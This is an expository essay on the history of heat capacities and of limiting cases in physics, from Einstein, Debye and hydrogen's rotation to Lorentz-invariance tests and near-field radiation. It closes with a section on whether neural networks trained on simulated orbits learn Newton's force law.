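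This would have been weaker evidence if θ were just a number chosen to fit each substance. In June 1910 Nernst's student Frederick Lindemann found a way to calculate it from the melting point. He assumed that a solid melts when its atoms swing through a certain fraction of the distance between them. By equipartition, which still works at the melting point of most solids, the average square of the swing is proportional to T/(mν²). Setting this proportional to the square of the distance between atoms gives

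ν = constant × √(Tₛ ÷ (M V^(2/3))),

where Tₛ is the melting temperature, M the atomic weight and V the volume of a mole. One constant served for every element. For copper the formula gives 5.1 million million vibrations per second, and the heat capacity gives 4.93 million million, according to the figures in Einstein's *The Problem of Specific Heats* (1911). For lead the values are 1.4 and 1.44. Einstein also calculated the frequency for silver from its compressibility and found agreement that he called "really surprising".

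### The Solvay conference

Nernst was slow to accept the reasoning behind the formula. In a Paris lecture in the spring of 1910, he praised its agreement with his data without mentioning quanta. The following January he called the quantum theory "a very odd rule, one might even say a grotesque one", but said that after its successes science had a duty to investigate it. *Early Work on Quantum Hypothesis* notes that his 1911 reports first confirmed the quantum hypothesis outside radiation.

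Nernst also wanted a meeting of leading physicists on the subject. Planck advised against it in 1910 because he thought too few of them yet found the state of the theory intolerable. Nernst went ahead, with money from the Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay, and 21 physicists met in Brussels for five days in the autumn of 1911. The invitation, based on Nernst's draft, listed the radiation formula and the predicted heat capacities as failures of classical theory. Lorentz reported on the radiation formula and Einstein on heat capacities. Einstein's more radical idea that light itself consists of quanta was not on the agenda.

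Jeans tried to save the classical theory of heat capacities at the Solvay conference. Poincaré objected that a theory should not need as many arbitrary constants as there are phenomena to explain. Others suggested, as Boltzmann had in the 1870s, that neighbouring atoms stick rigidly together in the cold and so lose some of their ways of moving. Einstein answered in his *Solvay Discussion Remarks* that a solid made of rigidly joined atoms could not be compressed, and that its infrared vibrations should fade as it cooled. Real solids can be compressed, and their infrared vibrations do not fade in the cold.

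By the last session the French physicist Marcel Brillouin, who described his own conclusions as timid, was certain that physics would have to include some kind of discontinuity. His colleague Paul Langevin was impressed that the theory had connected the wavelengths of infrared light a solid absorbs with the heat needed to warm it. Pais considers Einstein's ideas about light more profound, but finds that his work on solids won over far more physicists at the time. In 1913 Planck, Nernst and two colleagues recommended Einstein to the Prussian Academy partly for his theory of heat capacities, and excused his light quanta as speculation that had missed the target.

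### Where Einstein's formula failed

The measurements that supported Einstein's formula also showed its limit. The table compares Nernst and Lindemann's results for copper with values calculated from the formula, using a characteristic temperature of 240 K. The last column gives values from the theory that Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist in Zurich, published in 1912, using his characteristic temperature of 309 K.

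| Temperature (K) | Measured (share of 3R) | Einstein | Debye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 137 | 76% | 78% | 79% |
| 88 | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| 33.4 | 9.2% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| 27.7 | 5.4% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| 23.5 | 3.7% | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Einstein's formula fits the measurements at least as well as Debye's down to 88 K, but at 23.5 K it gives only about a tenth of the measured heat capacity. In 1905 James Dewar had already reported an average heat capacity for diamond between 20 and 85 K that was less than 1 per cent of 3R, but still about 200 times what Einstein's formula gives even at 85 K. Pais thinks Einstein did not know of Dewar's result when he wrote his paper, and that this was perhaps fortunate.

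Einstein attributed the error to his assumption of a single frequency. If two neighbouring atoms move in opposite directions, the bond between them is stretched and squeezed, so they vibrate faster than when they move together. A solid must therefore have a range of frequencies. As the temperature falls, the fast vibrations stop taking up heat before the slow ones do.

In 1911 Nernst and Lindemann found a better formula by averaging two versions of Einstein's, one with the frequency ν and one with ν/2. It fitted the data well without an extra constant. They tried to justify the half frequency by assigning half-sized quanta to the atoms' potential energy, but Einstein regarded the formula as a useful empirical rule that crudely approximated the true range of frequencies.

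### Debye's theory

To find that range, Debye treated the solid as a continuous elastic body and counted its sound waves, much as Rayleigh and Jeans had counted the waves in a cavity. The number of modes below a frequency ν is proportional to ν³. A continuous body would have infinitely many modes, but a solid of N atoms has only 3N. In *Zur Theorie der spezifischen Wärmen* (1912), Debye therefore stopped counting at the frequency νₘ where the total reached 3N. The number of modes below ν is then 3N(ν/νₘ)³, and the number per unit of frequency is 9Nν²/νₘ³.

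Each mode has Planck's average energy. With θ now standing for hνₘ/k and y for hν/kT, adding up the energies for a mole gives

U = 9RT × (T/θ)³ × ∫ y³ ÷ (e^y − 1) dy,

where y runs from 0 to θ/T. At low temperature this upper limit is so large that one can replace it with infinity. The integral becomes the number π⁴/15, so the energy is proportional to T⁴. Differentiating gives

C = 3R × (4π⁴/5) × (T/θ)³ = 3R × 77.9 × (T/θ)³.

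At low temperatures the heat capacity of a solid is proportional to T³, a result known as Debye's law. A mode of vibration takes up heat only if hν is not much larger than kT. Halving the temperature halves the highest frequency at which modes are active, so the number of active modes falls to an eighth, and the heat capacity falls with it. The energy of radiation in a cavity is proportional to T⁴ for the same reason, but this holds at every temperature because the number of radiation modes has no limit. In a solid the law is accurate to 1 per cent when T is below about θ/12, where θ is the solid's Debye temperature.

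At 10 K the two theories give completely different values for copper. In Einstein's, θ/T is 24 and the share of 3R is

24² × e^(−24) = 2 × 10⁻⁸.

In Debye's, with the modern value of 343 K for θ, the share is

77.9 × (10/343)³ = 2 × 10⁻³.

Einstein's value is about 90,000 times smaller. Nernst and Lindemann's formula also falls exponentially, so it too gives values that are far too low at very low temperatures. It agrees with Debye's formula to within about 2 per cent down to a quarter of θ, but at a fortieth of θ it gives less than a two-thousandth of Debye's value.

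Debye had a physical reason to trust his formula at low temperatures. It treats a solid as continuous, which is a very good approximation for long sound waves but a poor one for waves about as short as the distance between atoms. As the temperature falls, only the long waves remain active, so the approximation improves. The same change makes Einstein's assumption that atoms vibrate independently less accurate, because large numbers of neighbouring atoms move together in a long wave.

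Debye could also calculate θ from the density and elasticity of a metal. For aluminium he got 399 K, compared with 396 K from the heat capacities. For copper the figures were 329 K and 309 K, and for lead the error was about 20 per cent. His only direct evidence for the T³ law was one low-temperature measurement each on diamond, aluminium and copper, and he wrote that someone should test the law with a series of measurements on a single substance. In 1912 Max Born and Theodore von Kármán independently published a theory based on the arrangement of the atoms, which also gave the T³ law.

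The T³ law is incomplete for metals, because their free electrons add a heat capacity proportional to T. This contribution is tiny at ordinary temperatures, but it shrinks more slowly than the T³ term as the metal cools, and in copper it is the larger of the two below about 4 K. Nave, in *Debye's Contribution to Specific Heat Theory*, describes including it as the final step in explaining the heat capacities of cold metals.

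### Gases and the rotation of hydrogen

Quantum theory also explained why molecular vibrations add almost nothing to the heat capacity of air. The bond in a nitrogen molecule is so stiff that its vibration has a characteristic temperature of about 3,400 K. At 300 K the vibration contributes less than 0.2 per cent of the heat capacity that classical physics predicts for it, so the molecule behaves as if rigid. Chlorine has heavier atoms and a weaker bond, which lower the characteristic temperature to about 800 K, and at the same temperature its vibration contributes 57 per cent of the classical value. The effective number of energy terms is then 5 + 2 × 0.57, or 6.1. This gives a ratio of the two heat capacities of 1.33, close to the measured 1.32, which Boltzmann's model of rigid molecules could not explain.

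If vibrations could stop taking up heat at low temperatures, so could rotations. Nernst saw in 1911 that hydrogen was the gas to test. Its molecule is the lightest and has the smallest moment of inertia (a measure of how hard it is to set spinning), so the steps in its rotational energy are unusually large. When cooled, nitrogen and oxygen become liquid long before their rotation would stop taking up heat.

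Arnold Eucken measured the heat capacity of hydrogen gas at low temperatures in Nernst's laboratory and published the results in 1912. At room temperature, hydrogen's molar heat capacity at constant volume is 5R/2, of which rotation supplies R. At about 60 K, Eucken found only 3R/2, the value for a gas of single atoms. The molecules still had two atoms, but their rotation no longer contributed to the heat capacity.

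Explaining the shape of this decrease took fifteen years. Gearhart points out in *Walther Nernst, Albert Einstein, Otto Stern, and the Specific Heat of Hydrogen* that Nernst's own theory of 1911 did not quantize the rotation. It allowed molecules to spin at any speed and placed them in equilibrium with quantized oscillators. Einstein presented an improved version at the Solvay conference. According to *Einstein and Stern on Zero-Point Energy*, neither version could explain Eucken's results.

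In 1913 Einstein and Otto Stern assumed that a rotating molecule keeps some energy, called zero-point energy, even at absolute zero. Their heat capacity curve closely matched Eucken's data, and they suggested that zero-point energy might make some of the quantum assumptions unnecessary. But the match was accidental, because rotation has no zero-point energy.

Ehrenfest, Planck, Fritz Reiche, Erwin Schrödinger and others tried next, but had only limited success, according to Gearhart's *“Astonishing successes” and “bitter disappointment”* (2010). They had to infer the molecule's moment of inertia by fitting the heat capacity. In units of 10⁻⁴¹ g cm², Reiche obtained 2.2 to 2.3 in 1919, Richard Tolman 1.39 in 1923 and Schrödinger 1.43 to 1.48 in 1924. Spectra gave values between 1.25 and 1.85, which seemed to confirm this range. But those spectral lines came from molecules in excited states,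 and the molecules in a cold gas are in their lowest electronic state.

Gerhard Dieke and John Hopfield first observed absorption from this lowest state in 1926, in the far ultraviolet. Takeo Hori, working at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, then analysed the ultraviolet bands in detail and found a moment of inertia of 4.67, more than twice the accepted value. This seemed to make the problem worse. By quantum mechanics, a rotating molecule with moment of inertia J has the energies

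n(n + 1)h² ÷ 8π²J, for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With Hori's value, the energy step from n = 0 to n = 1 corresponds to about 172 K. If hydrogen molecules could make that transition, rotation at 60 K would still contribute slightly more to the heat capacity than classical theory predicts.

The American physicist David Dennison, who was also in Copenhagen, found the answer in 1927. Werner Heisenberg had shown the year before that identical particles obey a symmetry rule, and the two nuclei of a hydrogen molecule are identical protons. The rule links the molecule's rotation to the directions of the protons' spins. Molecules with opposed spins, called parahydrogen, can have only even values of n, while those with parallel spins, called orthohydrogen, can have only odd values. The smallest steps are therefore from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, which correspond to about 517 and 862 K, or three and five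 times the step from 0 to 1. Earlier theorists had included steps that the molecule cannot take, and had compensated by using too small a moment of inertia.

Dennison also had to assume that hydrogen keeps its room-temperature ratio of three ortho molecules to every para molecule when it is cooled. The ratio is three to one because parallel spins can combine in three ways and opposed spins in only one. Gearhart (2008), in *David Dennison, the specific heat of hydrogen*, explains that the two forms turn into each other so slowly that cooling leaves the ratio unchanged. Dennison therefore calculated the heat capacity of each form separately and combined them in that ratio. At 60 K this gives less than 2 per cent of the classical rotational share, in line with Eucken's measurement. The result was also persuasive evidence that the proton has spin.

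Cold hydrogen takes a long time to reach equilibrium between its two forms, orthohydrogen and parahydrogen, although Boltzmann and Jeans had been wrong to blame slow equilibrium for the failures of equipartition. With a catalyst the two forms reach equilibrium, and the measured heat capacity follows a different curve from that of hydrogen cooled without one.

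## Where the old laws still hold, and whether they gave warning of their limits

Engineers still use Newton's laws to calculate the loads on bridges, and radio astronomers still use the Rayleigh-Jeans law to convert signal strength into a temperature. These laws are limiting cases, meaning each follows from a newer law when some ratio becomes very small or very large. Physicists can also use that ratio to estimate the older law's error, but they could not do so until they had the newer law.

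### The ratios that set the limits

Written as a series in v/c, the relativistic kinetic energy (γ − 1)m₀c² is

½m₀v² × (1 + 3v²/4c² + 5v⁴/8c⁴ + …).

The part in front of the bracket is Newton's expression.

For heat radiation and heat capacities, the ratio is x = hν/kT. Planck's average energy for an oscillator is hν/(e^x − 1). When x is small, this is close to kT(1 − x/2), and the leading term kT gives both the Rayleigh-Jeans law and the heat capacity 3R. When x is large, subtracting 1 makes almost no difference, and the energy is close to hν e^(−x), as in Wien's law.

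| Older law | Accurate when | Error near that limit | Error reaches 1% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's kinetic energy | v/c is small | too low by ¾(v/c)² | 0.115 of the speed of light |
| Rayleigh-Jeans law | x is small | too high by x/2 | x = 0.02 (2.4 mm at 300 K) |
| Heat capacity of 3R | x is small | too high by x²/12 | x = 0.35 (about 200 K for lead, 3,800 K for diamond) |
| Wien's law | x is large | too low by e^(−x) | x = 4.6 (10 µm at 300 K) |

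The error in Wien's law shrinks much faster than the others away from the boundary. At a twentieth of the speed of light, Newton's formula is still wrong by 0.2 per cent, which a careful experiment could detect, whereas Wien's law at x = 20 is wrong by two parts in a billion.

Astronomers had known the speed of light since the seventeenth century and could have divided any planet's speed by it. But the speed of light has no special role in Newton's mechanics, so they had no reason to use that ratio to judge where his laws would hold until Einstein made the speed of light part of mechanics in 1905.

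The ratio for radiation had appeared earlier, since Wien's displacement law contains ν/T, as Klein (1961) points out. In Wien's law of 1896, the exponent is this ratio multiplied by a constant, but the law was supposed to hold for every value of the ratio. In June 1900 Rayleigh suggested that his own formula might be right when wavelength times temperature is "great", but he did not say compared with what. Planck's textbook chapter *The Law of the Normal Distribution Of Energy* gives the value to compare it with, ch/k, or about 14,400 µm·K. For solids, nobody could have written the ratio down before 1900, because equipartition does not involve the frequency.

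### What physicists could have found on paper

Some of these failures left traces in the theory itself, which a physicist could have found without making any new measurement.

The clearest warning was that equipartition gives radiation infinite energy. This proved that at least one assumption was false, but not which one. It could have been that energy takes a continuous range of values, that the number of modes is unlimited, or that radiation in a real oven reaches equilibrium, which was the assumption Jeans gave up. The infinity also did not show where the classical radiation law fails, because it comes from the shortest waves, while the law already fails badly in the infrared.

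Wien's law contains no contradiction. Rayleigh objected that the radiation it predicts levels off at high temperature, and this does happen where the law is badly wrong, 37 per cent too low at x = 1. But he only judged the levelling-off implausible, and Planck had already explained it away.

The Dulong-Petit rule seemed sound, though it had one odd consequence. If a solid's heat capacity is constant, the entropy it gains in warming from T₁ to T₂ is 3R ln(T₂/T₁), which grows without limit as T₁ approaches absolute zero. Nobody had a reason to object to this until Nernst made his proposal about entropy at absolute zero in December 1905, thirty years after Weber's measurements on diamond had shown that the rule could fail.

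Newton's mechanics is consistent too, and the conflict appeared only when physicists combined it with electromagnetism. If velocities add, someone who chases a light wave at a tenth of the speed of light should see it recede at nine tenths of that speed, but Maxwell's equations give only one speed. Most physicists avoided the conflict by assuming that the equations hold exactly only for an observer at rest in the ether. They could not tell from the conflict alone whether to change the mechanics, the electromagnetism or the ether. Einstein later recalled, in a passage quoted in *On the eve of the LHC* (2008), that soon after 1900 he saw that neither mechanics nor electromagnetism could be exactly valid "except in limiting cases".

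In *The Theory of Radiation and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Hendrik Lorentz (1901) starts from the fact that black-body radiation at a given temperature is strongest at a definite wavelength. The only constant in Maxwell's equations for empty space is the speed of light, which cannot determine a length. Matter must therefore determine this wavelength, and since the radiation is the same for every substance, all substances must have something in common.

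To find out what, he compared a body with an imaginary copy in which all lengths and times are a times as large, so that speeds stay the same, and the density of charge is q times as large. The equations of motion then require the energy of the radiation per unit volume to change by a factor a²q², and the energy of each molecule, which is proportional to the temperature, by a⁵q². By the fourth-power law of Stefan and Boltzmann,

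a²q² = (a⁵q²)⁴, and therefore a³q = 1.

The quantity a³q is the factor by which the charge of each particle changes, so the charge must stay the same. Lorentz concluded that all matter probably has the charge of the electron in common. He was right that the theory lacked a universal constant, but the missing constant was Planck's constant, h, not the charge. The charge and the temperature do define a length, but it is about 170 times shorter than the wavelength at which a black body radiates most strongly.

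Calculation can thus show that a set of assumptions cannot all be true everywhere. In these cases it did not settle which assumption to drop, and it pointed to the right range only for Wien's law. A law could also be free of contradictions and still fail, as the Dulong-Petit rule did for cold diamond, where it was wrong by a factor of eight. Newton's mechanics and Einstein's are both consistent, so only measurement could decide between them.

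A theory can also have a mathematical defect that no experiment has exposed. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, gives its predictions as a series in powers of a small number, about 1/137. *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025) recounts how Freeman Dyson hoped around 1950 to prove that the series converges, but instead found a simple argument that it does not. If the small number were negative, adding electrons and positrons could lower the energy without limit, which could not happen if the series converged. Dyson concluded that "new physics is unavoidable". The first few terms nevertheless agree extremely well with experiment.

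### Fermi's theory of beta decay

One calculation predicted that a theory would fail, but gave much too high an energy for the failure. In 1933 Enrico Fermi described beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and a neutrino, as an event at a single point. One constant, G, sets the strength of this interaction and equals 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV squared in particle physicists' units, where a GeV is a billion electronvolts.

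Because G has the units of one over energy squared, it has to be multiplied by the square of an energy to give a probability amplitude, the quantity whose square gives a probability. The predicted amplitudes therefore grow with energy until the probabilities exceed 100 per cent. Bechtle, Chall and colleagues (2022), in *Bottoms Up*, estimate that this happens near 1/√G, about 300 GeV. For a neutrino colliding with an electron, *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (2009) gives the stricter calculation:

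largest possible energy = √(π√2/G) ≈ 620 GeV.

Both figures appear in the literature. *Probing New Physics* attributes the lower one to an estimate of where quantum corrections must be cut off, and the higher one to the simplest version of the collision.

In 1983 physicists at CERN discovered the W boson, the particle that transmits the force in beta decay, with a mass of about 80 GeV. At energies near this mass, the interaction no longer behaves as if it happened at a point. If g is the strength with which the W acts on other particles, m its mass and p the momentum it carries (in energy units), Fermi's constant strength g²/m² becomes

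g² ÷ (m² − p²) = (g²/m²) × (1 + p²/m² + …).

Fermi's theory is thus the limiting case in which p/m is small. In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the correction is at most about two parts in a million. It reaches 1 per cent at 8 GeV, and at 80 GeV the series is useless. The warning was correct, but the new particle appeared at about an eighth of the energy at which Fermi's theory gives impossible probabilities.

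The calculation was inaccurate because experiments at low energy measure only the ratio g/m, where g is the strength of the coupling and m is the mass of the W. *On the Validity of the Effective Field Theory Approach* (Contino, Falkowski and colleagues, 2016) works out the range of masses this allows. The measured lifetime of the muon implies that m is about g × 123 GeV. If g were a thousandth, Fermi's theory would have failed at about 0.1 GeV, just above the muon's mass. If g were about 4π, the largest value such a theory can plausibly allow, the W could have weighed 1,500 GeV. The actual value of g is about 0.65. *Anomalous Gauge Boson Interactions* explains that the energy at which probabilities seem to exceed 100 per cent is only an upper bound on the new particle's mass, and is far above that mass when the coupling is weak.

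Combining theory with precise data gave a much lower limit for Fermi's theory. *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* describes estimates of only 2 to 3 GeV, which most physicists ignored. The estimates were based on rare processes that quantum corrections should have made far more common than they are. The explanation turned out to be another new particle, the charm quark, which experimenters found in 1974.

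According to *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking in Historical Perspective* (2015), adding a W boson to Fermi's theory eases the problem for collisions between neutrinos and electrons but creates a new one when an electron and a positron turn into two W bosons. The full electroweak theory removes this new problem with two more particles, the Z and the Higgs boson.

### Theories with a stated range

Many particle physicists now regard every theory they have as an effective theory, meant for a limited range of energies. Bechtle and colleagues emphasise that such a theory includes its own limit of validity, an energy Λ at which unknown physics is expected to begin. Its predictions are series in E/Λ, so a physicist can estimate the error at any energy E. A formula fitted to data, or an AI model trained on data, normally includes no such estimate.

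This approach has become common because the Large Hadron Collider has found no particles beyond the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces. Physicists add to the Standard Model every correction its symmetries allow, each divided by a power of Λ, and measure how large the corrections could be. In Bechtle and colleagues' count of papers on the Higgs boson, the share using this method rose from 3.6 per cent in 2010 to more than 23 per cent in 2019.

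The stated range still depends on an assumption because, as Fermi's theory shows, low-energy data do not separate Λ from the strength of the new interaction. Contino and colleagues therefore recommend that experimenters publish several sets of limits, each using only collisions below a different maximum energy. A theorist who assumes a particular Λ can then use the sets whose maximum energy is safely below it.

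A physicist in 1890 could have treated Newton's mechanics the same way by writing the kinetic energy as ½mv²(1 + v²/V² + …), with an unknown speed V. Observations of the planets would have shown that V must be very large, without knowledge of relativity. But the method would have failed for Wien's law. The natural small quantity there is 1/x, and a correction of e^(−x) is smaller than any power of it. The physicist would have found that every coefficient in the series was zero and might have concluded that the law was exact.

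Philosophers disagree about what we can conclude about the world from a successful limiting case. Effective realism, which *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) attributes to Porter Williams and James Fraser, among others, holds that we should believe what a theory implies about unobservable things, but only within the theory's range. The paper argues that this position fails for gravity, because the effective quantum theory of gravity gives no realistic account of spacetime even where its predictions are valid.

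Thomas Kuhn raised an older objection in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), arguing that the low-speed limit of relativity only looks like Newton's mechanics because "mass" means something different in each theory. The history of radiation supports a more modest version of this argument, that a law can remain accurate within a limit even when the physical assumptions behind it are wrong. Wien's law is an exact limit of Planck's, but Wien derived it by assuming that a molecule's speed fixes the wavelength it emits, which is false. The Rayleigh-Jeans law is also a correct limit, although it wrongly assumes that the energy of a mode varies continuously.

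Effective realists can reply that some features of a theory are insensitive to what happens at higher energies, and that we should believe only in those. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) reports the philosopher Laura Ruetsche's objection that the calculations showing this insensitivity compare only quantum field theories with one another, and the true theory may be of another kind. Lorentz's proof of 1908 is a good precedent for her worry, because it covered every system that obeys Hamilton's equations, but the correct theory was not in that class.

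There may also be no final theory. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) describes the possibility of a tower of theories, each accurate only within its own range of energies, with no single theory from which they all follow. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) finds that this picture suits people who regard theories as tools for prediction, but that many realists dislike it because they believe everything else depends on a fundamental level.

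### Relativity at the highest energies

Physicists now test relativity much as the imaginary physicist of 1890 would have tested Newton's laws. They assume that it fails at some unknown energy and measure how high that energy must be. They usually compare the result with the Planck energy, 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV. This is the modern version of a unit derived from Planck's work, in which he noticed that h, c and the constant of gravitation together define natural units of length, mass and time. Many attempts at a quantum theory of gravity suggest that relativity might fail near the Planck energy.

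If so, the speed of light in empty space might depend slightly on the energy E of each photon. In the simplest case it would be

v = c × (1 ± E/E₁),

where E₁ is the unknown energy. The effect would be tiny, but it would add up over a long journey.

On 9 October 2022 the brightest gamma-ray burst ever recorded, GRB 221009A, reached the Earth after travelling for about two billion years. The LHAASO observatory in Sichuan detected more than 64,000 of its photons at energies of 0.2 to 7 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV). If E₁ were the Planck energy, a 1 TeV photon would have arrived about six seconds earlier or later than one of very low energy. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, sorted the photons into ten groups by energy and looked for a delay between them. They found none, and concluded that E₁ is at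 least about ten times the Planck energy. The speed of a 1 TeV photon therefore differs from c by at most about one part in 10¹⁷.

Piran and Ofengeim (2023), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A*, analysed the public data independently and obtained a limit of about six times the Planck energy. Hua, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High Energies Using LHAASO Observations of GRB221009A*, added photons of up to 13 TeV. They shifted the arrival times by trial delays and looked for the delay that made the burst sharpest. Their limits are 17 times the Planck energy if lower-energy photons travel faster, and 11 times if higher-energy photons do. These limits are less secure than they look, because they depend on how one divides the time into intervals, and the method assumes that the source emitted photons of all energies together.

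The limits are much weaker if the change in speed depends on the square of the photon's energy. In that case, the data of Cao and colleagues show only that the unknown energy is more than 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the Planck energy.

A different test sets a far stricter limit, but only for photons that would travel faster than c. Above a certain energy, such photons would decay into an electron and a positron or split into three lower-energy photons, so the spectrum of a distant source would stop abruptly. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2026) reports photons of up to 3,700 TeV from a double star about 29,000 light years away, with no sign of a cut-off. This raises the limit to more than a hundredth of the Planck energy, nearly ten times the previous best.

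### Heat across a nanometre gap

Planck's law has a limit that physicists can reach in the laboratory. Planck assumed at the beginning of his textbook that all the spaces and surfaces he considered were large compared with the wavelength of the radiation. Under this condition, no two bodies can exchange more heat by radiation than two black bodies would. At room temperature most of the radiation has wavelengths around 10 µm, so according to *Nanoscale Heat Transfer* (2013), deviations from the law begin when the gap between bodies is about that size.

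The extra heat comes from electromagnetic fields that Planck's calculation leaves out. Unlike the waves that escape from a hot surface, these fields stay close to it and fade within a fraction of a wavelength. They carry no energy across a wide gap, but if another body is close enough, they reach it and deliver energy, a process that *A near-field radiative heat transfer device* (2018) describes as tunnelling.

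In early experiments, the heat flow did not exceed the black-body limit. Narayanaswamy, Shen and Chen (2009), in *Near-field radiative heat transfer between a sphere and a substrate*, recall that in one experiment with metal plates it increased as the gap narrowed, but only to about 1/29 of Planck's value. They used a glass sphere 50 µm wide instead of a second plate, which avoids having to keep two flat surfaces parallel, and measured a heat flow above the limit.

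Araki, Won and Wang (2026), in *Observing Colossal and Tunable Near-field Thermal Radiation*, reached much smaller gaps. They glued a silica sphere 100 µm wide to the end of a glass fibre that also served as a thermometer, and lowered it towards a quartz plate at 77 °C in a vacuum. The near-field heat transfer per unit area equalled the black-body limit at a gap of about 1 µm. At 10 nm it was about 2,600 times the limit with the quartz plate and about 900 times with doped silicon.

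These factors apply only to the small part of the sphere closest to the plate. The total heat flow per degree, which includes ordinary radiation from the rest of the sphere, little more than doubled as the gap narrowed from 1 µm to 10 nanometres, rising from 52 to 118 billionths of a watt. With quartz, most of the extra heat crosses the gap in the narrow band of wavelengths that the crystal reflects strongly. Rubens obtained his residual rays from this kind of band.

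The measurements agree well with fluctuational electrodynamics, a theory that applies Maxwell's equations to the random currents in warm matter. It keeps Planck's average energy for an oscillator but includes the fields that stay near the surface as well as the waves that leave it.

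## AI models trained on a limited range of physical data

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters, which a computer fits to examples. The conditions that the examples cover are the network's training range. Researchers have trained networks on simulated orbits, videos of moving balls and decades of weather, then tested their predictions outside that range. The orbit and video networks mostly did badly. Some weather models now forecast record heat better than the leading physics-based system, partly because weather that is new in one place has often happened somewhere else.

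### What test data can miss

Suppose a network has to learn how a particle's kinetic energy depends on its speed, and all its examples come from particles moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light (c). At 0.1c, Newton's formula gives an energy of 0.00500 m₀c² and the relativistic formula gives 0.00504 m₀c², less than 1 per cent more. At 0.9c, the formulas give 0.405 and 1.294 m₀c², so the true energy is 3.2 times Newton's value.

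The two formulas are hard to distinguish using measurements at low speed. The energy can be written as ½m₀v²(1 + av²/c²), where a is 0 in Newton's mechanics and 0.75 in relativity. With 100 measurements spread evenly between 0 and 0.1c, each with a random error of 5 per cent, the best estimate of a has an uncertainty of about 1.1, which is too large to distinguish between the two values. Showing convincingly that a is not zero would take about 2,000 such measurements, free of any systematic error. Even with the exact value of a, this formula gives only half the true energy at 0.9c.

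Researchers normally test a network on randomly chosen examples held out of training, which come from the same range of speeds as the training examples. A network that had learned Newton's formula would therefore score as well as one that had learned Einstein's, and so would a network whose output was accurate below 0.1c and meaningless above it. Wien's radiation law similarly fit the data well in the 1890s, when nearly all the measurements came from short wavelengths.

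### Simulated orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits accurately would also learn the force. They were looking for the network's world model, meaning what it had learned about how its subject works, apart from how accurately it predicts.

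The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions either weekly or every six months. They trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next word. To turn positions into word-like symbols, they divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. On solar systems outside the training data, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

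The researchers then applied a test they call an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the way it tends to generalize from a few examples of a new task. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion follows from its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small sets of examples, each using a different simple function of this state to determine the right answers. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set and compared each copy's answers for different new orbits. If the network had learned to work with Newtonian states, each copy should have given nearly the same answer for two orbits in nearly the same state. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for orbits in similar states, and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

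They also trained the network to predict the force on a planet. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Five samples of the network's predictions led to five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search was able to find the right law, and did so all five times when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true states.

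A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network cannot infer it from positions. To keep this from making the task unfair, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from every test orbit in the training data, so the network only had to learn the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. Three language models from 2025 also did poorly on a small version of the task, although the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces.

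The network failed at a new task on test orbits from within its training range, so these results do not show what happens outside that range.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. They examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had only partly learned which bins lie close together. The best linear formula for recovering positions from these numbers had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map of space can hardly calculate the distance in Newton's law. More bins also require more data: in a simpler test with points on a sine wave, doubling the number of bins increased the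 number of examples needed to learn an equally good map by a factor of about 2.2.

Liu and colleagues made three changes in a smaller experiment of their own. They gave the network exact coordinates instead of bins. They added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct its mistakes instead of compounding them. Finally, they cut the number of past positions it could use from 100 to two. Two are enough for Newton's mechanics if the time step Δt is short, because

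next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × force ÷ mass.

In a network given 100 past positions, a linear formula could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). In a network given two past positions, a linear formula could recover the force (R² about 0.999) more accurately than the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

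This is good evidence that the design of the network matters, but the experiment was easier than the original because all the planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the force depended only on position. If the star's mass varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data, the network would need two positions to calculate the planet's velocity and a third to calculate how quickly the velocity was changing, and hence the star's mass. Finding the force inside a network also does not prove that the network uses it. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by test scores would have picked the one without the force law.

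Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with the right mechanism would also work in unfamiliar conditions, but neither they nor Vafa and colleagues tested orbits outside the training range.

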